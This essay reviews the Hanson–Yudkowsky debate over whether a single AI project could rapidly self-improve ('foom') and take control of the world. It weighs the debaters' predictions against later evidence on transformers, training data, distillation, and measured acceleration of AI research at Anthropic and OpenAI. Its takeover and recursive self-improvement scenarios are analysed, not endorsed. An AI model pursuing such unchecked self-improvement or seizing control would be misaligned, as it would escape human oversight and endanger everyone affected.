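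Hanson replied that a plan to serve everyone's considered wishes is still one person's plan, and that many people would not be grateful for it. Yudkowsky compared this objection to calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. He argued that someone who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all.

The pie argument is a reasonable answer to the charge of selfishness, but not to Hanson's worry about how other people would react. Those people would have to trust both the programmers' intentions and their competence, and Yudkowsky himself said that even the programmers could not confirm by testing that they had succeeded.

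The disagreement shrank a few days later, when Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. Hanson imagined a dozen people around a ring that would make its owner invincible. If they could not make a deal and someone was about to seize it, he would grab it himself, provided he expected to use it better. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him first. As he would again in 2011, he approved of Yudkowsky's work on such plans and objected only that overestimating the danger would draw too much attention away from other important problems.

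### What did Yudkowsky know?

At the end of "Wrapping Up", Hanson challenged Yudkowsky to explain his confidence. Yudkowsky replied the next day in "True Sources of Disagreement", without claiming to have a secret. He wrote that the world had "shattered" twice before, when the first replicator appeared and when human intelligence did. He could not believe it would fail to shatter a third time, when minds would think thousands or millions of times faster and change far more in size and design than they had between chimpanzees and humans. Hanson suggested that his colleague Garrett Jones, an economist who specialised in intelligence and growth, might judge their growth models. Yudkowsky was interested, but doubted that economists had learned any rules that would hold for minds unlike human ones.

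Yudkowsky also argued that his prediction was less specific than it sounded. Predicting that a lottery ticket will lose takes no special knowledge, because almost all tickets lose. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 operations in sequence in a week and about 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky considered that range narrow, so he thought a foom would probably take less than a week or more than a century. If it took more than a century, a faster AI would overtake it. He called this version of the argument "pretty naive", and it works only if nothing ties an AI's growth to human speeds, as Hanson thought customers and other developers would.

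Yudkowsky admitted that he had not yet written much about the supply of powerful insights, the topic Hanson cared about most. He offered Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on each other, as an example of a deep insight. But AI researchers already had Bayes nets in 2008, and one example could not show that many more insights would follow in quick succession.

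## What has the development of AI since 2008 shown about the dispute?

After 2008, AI developed in a direction that neither man had favoured. In 2012 AlexNet, a program for recognising images, put neural networks at the centre of the field. A neural network learns by adjusting many numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit its training examples. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could create human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky had also been dismissive of neural networks, and wanted a design that its programmers understood in depth. Even so, people have cited the success of neural networks as evidence for each man's side of the dispute.

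### Architecture or content?

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that events were supporting his side. AlphaGo Zero, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. It had one neural network where earlier versions had two. It used none of the knowledge that human players had built up over centuries, yet it played better than the versions trained on human games. Yudkowsky thought this counted against Hanson, who had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture and AI projects to depend on components from many other firms. Go programs had also gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than humans in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

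Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple tools that beat people at one kind of task, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. He thought a foom would require a team to find the last missing tool, but he doubted such a tool existed, because most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can produce its own practice games. Most of the world is not a closed system like this. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map, needed human games to get started. The large language models that followed learned mainly from human writing.

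Language models support part of each man's position. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Yudkowsky's post years later, pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, combined a simple standard architecture with a lot of computing power and beat many specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky, because Hanson had expected broad ability to need thousands of separate modules. But the models got their knowledge from an enormous amount of human text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content.

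In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had described in arguing with Hanson. He took this to mean that reality was further from Hanson's position than his own view had been. He was also admitting that he had not foreseen how far researchers would get by giving fairly simple methods more data and computing power, which is roughly how Hanson had always explained most AI progress.

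### How much came from a few insights?

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson asked for evidence that a few powerful insights into architecture drive progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for language models. It measures each innovation by the computing power it saves in training. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the computation, the gain is tenfold.

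In one study, researchers trained small models, removed innovations one at a time, and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the reduction in a model with all the innovations was only 7.9-fold.

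The transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017, lets a model compare all parts of a text with each other directly. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads a text in order and carries a memory forward. Unlike the other changes, this one gave a larger advantage the more computation Gundlach and colleagues used. They then extrapolated the trend to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023.

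| Change | Estimated gain by 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

(The shares are logarithmic, because the gains multiply.)

One design change thus accounts for more than eight doublings of efficiency. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Hanson's, and is the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for. But it supports foom much less. The transformer's advantage is modest in small experiments and becomes enormous only in very large ones, so a small project might not notice such an insight and could not fully exploit it. A foom also needs many insights in quick succession, and Gundlach and colleagues identified two large ones between 2012 and 2023.

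The 352 figure is also uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, tiny by 2023 standards. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, calls it heroic to extend the trend across five orders of magnitude of computing power, but still gives the result considerable weight.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one publicly known recipe for building a language model from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models using different combinations of these recipes and public text collections from the same period. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

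Patel and Han's oldest recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest architectural change. The two studies are therefore compatible. The transformer was a large improvement, and after it, better data seems to have mattered more than better design. Patel and Han warned that careful selection of text probably helps small models like theirs more than large ones. They also thought many design changes were valuable mainly because they made it possible to train much larger models, a benefit that a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

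A collection of text may not be "content" in Hanson's sense. Developers can add to it, filter it and share it, as his definition requires. But once a model has learned from the text, the knowledge is spread through its weights, and nobody can easily take out one piece and sell it.

### Scoring the predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checks both men's predictions against what had happened by then. It uses only the collected debate, to avoid picking out each man's best or worst remarks from elsewhere, and covers only questions on which strong evidence had arrived. For each question, it compares how much the evidence would have surprised each man's followers.

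| Question | Who was closer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-built store of knowledge, promising? | Yudkowsky | Language models far surpassed it without using it |
| Would AI come before ems? | Yudkowsky | AI advanced quickly, and ems seemed as distant as in 2008 |
| Could AI systems share what they had learned? | Hanson | Architectures converged, and developers reuse trained networks |
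| Would one project's improvements help others? | Hanson | A better transformer helps with speech, images and text |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Progress depended on a huge increase in computing power |
| Can the right architecture do without human knowledge? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero could, but language models rely on it |

The overall verdict is that Hanson did a little better, though a reader who gives Cyc enough weight could call it a draw.

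Hanson was badly wrong about Cyc. He had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but the reverse happened. By 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. His bet on ems was also mistaken, but it was more modest and the error was smaller.

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. But between 2012 and 2020, researchers doubled the computing power they used to train AI systems about every six months, and the better results nearly always needed the larger runs. One reader replied that if researchers had had the transformer paper in 2008, they would have got a long way on the hardware of the time. This may be true, but they would still have needed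 much more of that hardware than the single desktop in Yudkowsky's estimate.

Readers of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also disputed the general approach. One thought Hanson's views implied that deep learning could not work, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering. Another compared the debate to astrology, since people could still argue about what the predictions meant after they were due to be checked. That seems too harsh for Cyc and ems, where the outcomes are clear, but fairer for the question of whether AI progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* leans towards Hanson on this question, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4 to hundreds of small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues later found that one big insight had contributed more than all the small ones they tested.

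### Do improvements spread?

Hanson was clearly right that AI architectures would converge. Yudkowsky's case in 2008 rested partly on the variety of AI designs, which has largely disappeared. Today most leading systems are transformers of some kind, and a published improvement to one can help nearly all the others.

Yudkowsky's second argument, that even AIs with the same design would store what they learned in different "languages", has held up better. Developers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their weights, but readers of the comparison pointed out that this generally works only if the networks began as copies of one network and shared their early training. Two language models that different companies trained from scratch can't simply exchange what they learned. One reader thought that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, and that this would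 surprise Hanson much more than Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's barrier turned out to be real, but developers can easily get around it through distillation, which spreads knowledge by training one model on the outputs of another. The models' internal languages don't need to match. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an older model, BERT, and took 3 per cent as much computing power to train. By 2023 hobbyists were using text from GPT-4 to improve much weaker models that they could run themselves.

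Rivals can also catch up by working out what a leader has done. OpenAI's o1 was an early model that reasons at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match it within months, with less computing power for training. A lead of a few months is enough to earn a lot of money, but not to take control of the world unless progress during those months is much faster than it has been so far.

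Secrecy works in the other direction. Hanson had assumed that a project which stopped sharing would be cut off from other people's work, but a company can keep its own discoveries secret and still read everybody else's papers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes an example of such secrecy in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data but then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could speed up other developers.

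If the best innovations are useful mainly in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues concluded, then publishing them helps a company with huge computing resources much more than a small one. This makes a few giant laboratories more likely than Hanson's large community of developers. It also makes Yudkowsky's small team in a basement less likely, since the team could read about the transformer but could not afford to train a large one.

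### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky's main argument for foom was that AI would improve AI, and by late 2026 this had begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

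The estimate relies on an index that combines many tests of ability. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to the tests, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Anthropic was pulling ahead.

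METR guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic went from a speed of 1 to about 2. If the causes simply add up, it would have reached only about 1.2 without help from AI.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a narrower measure, how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at research work. In October they completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

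The limit Häggström saw in Yudkowsky's reply about Engelbart also applies here. Even if agents could do 46 per cent of all research work instantly, which is a very generous assumption, the other 54 per cent would take as long as before, so research as a whole would be only about 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes a similar point about bottlenecks and adds that people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a system. However, the possible speedup grows as agents take over more of the work, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

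None of this is a foom. The agents work inside large companies with human colleagues and use chips from other firms, and at least two rival companies have them. A doubled rate of progress is also far short of the growth needed to take an AI from weak to all-powerful in weeks, or even in two years, Yudkowsky's longer limit.

But the figures don't rule out a foom later. A rate of progress that doubles once and then holds steady is not explosive, but one year's acceleration can't show whether the rate will keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's evidence as showing neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns so far. By what he called a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement might be less than a year away. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic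 that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Economists and forecasters now study this question by estimating the returns to software research, a measure of how much progress extra research effort brings. The threshold is 1, as it is for p in the illustrative growth equation above, and Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall both above and below 1.

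Epoch AI also describes how the need for computing power could slow an AI's self-improvement. If large gains in software appear only when developers use more computing power, an AI can't get far by reasoning about its own code and has to wait for more chips. Automated researchers might find ways around this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the time it takes to collect training data about real jobs, and concludes that this would slow an explosion but not stop it. In 2008, Hanson accused Yudkowsky of leaving out these kinds of obstacles, which researchers can now at least try to measure.

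### Hanson's later views

Hanson kept his doubts about foom through most of these changes. In 2014 he responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which treats a sudden takeover by one project as a serious possibility. Hanson asked how a small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world, which was already trying as hard as it could. Better software may help people write better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much, the project gains little on them. He compared Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square.

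The point about outsiders remains strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI is speeding up their research. Another part of the 2014 argument now looks weaker. Hanson wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable architecture make a huge difference compared with another, but the transformer has since done so. He also thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities.

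In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again gave a long forecast, putting human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several, whereas in 2008 he had thought it more likely than not within a century. He argued that innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that it comes mostly from many small advances and rarely from a few large ones. Even the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly over time. He agreed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, was a lump, but said computing had produced similar ones for 70 years. He reasoned that if progress is smooth and the field is perhaps halfway to its goal after many decades, it will probably not cover the other half in the next five years.

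The reasoning is sound if the starting estimate is right, but Hanson based that estimate largely on experienced researchers' sense of how much work remained. Seven years later, AI agents were completing nearly half of the research tasks in OpenAI's sample, and a forecast of a century or more now looks far too long.

In the same interview, Hanson said he might change his view of intelligence if he saw large, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. The transformer fits that description, but its history also partly supports his view. Although researchers found it in one step, its benefits arrived over years as companies built larger and larger models. Progress was therefore fairly smooth, which gave rivals time to copy the discovery and everyone else time to notice it.

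By 2023 Hanson was again arguing that foom requires an unlikely combination of events, and he offered his liability scheme to people who feared it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives his 2023 estimate of the chance of AI "doom" as below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's as above 99 per cent. One reader objected that Hanson had elsewhere put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30 per cent. If that is right, much of the gap between their estimates comes from what they count as doom, because Hanson can regard a future in which AIs replace humans as good.
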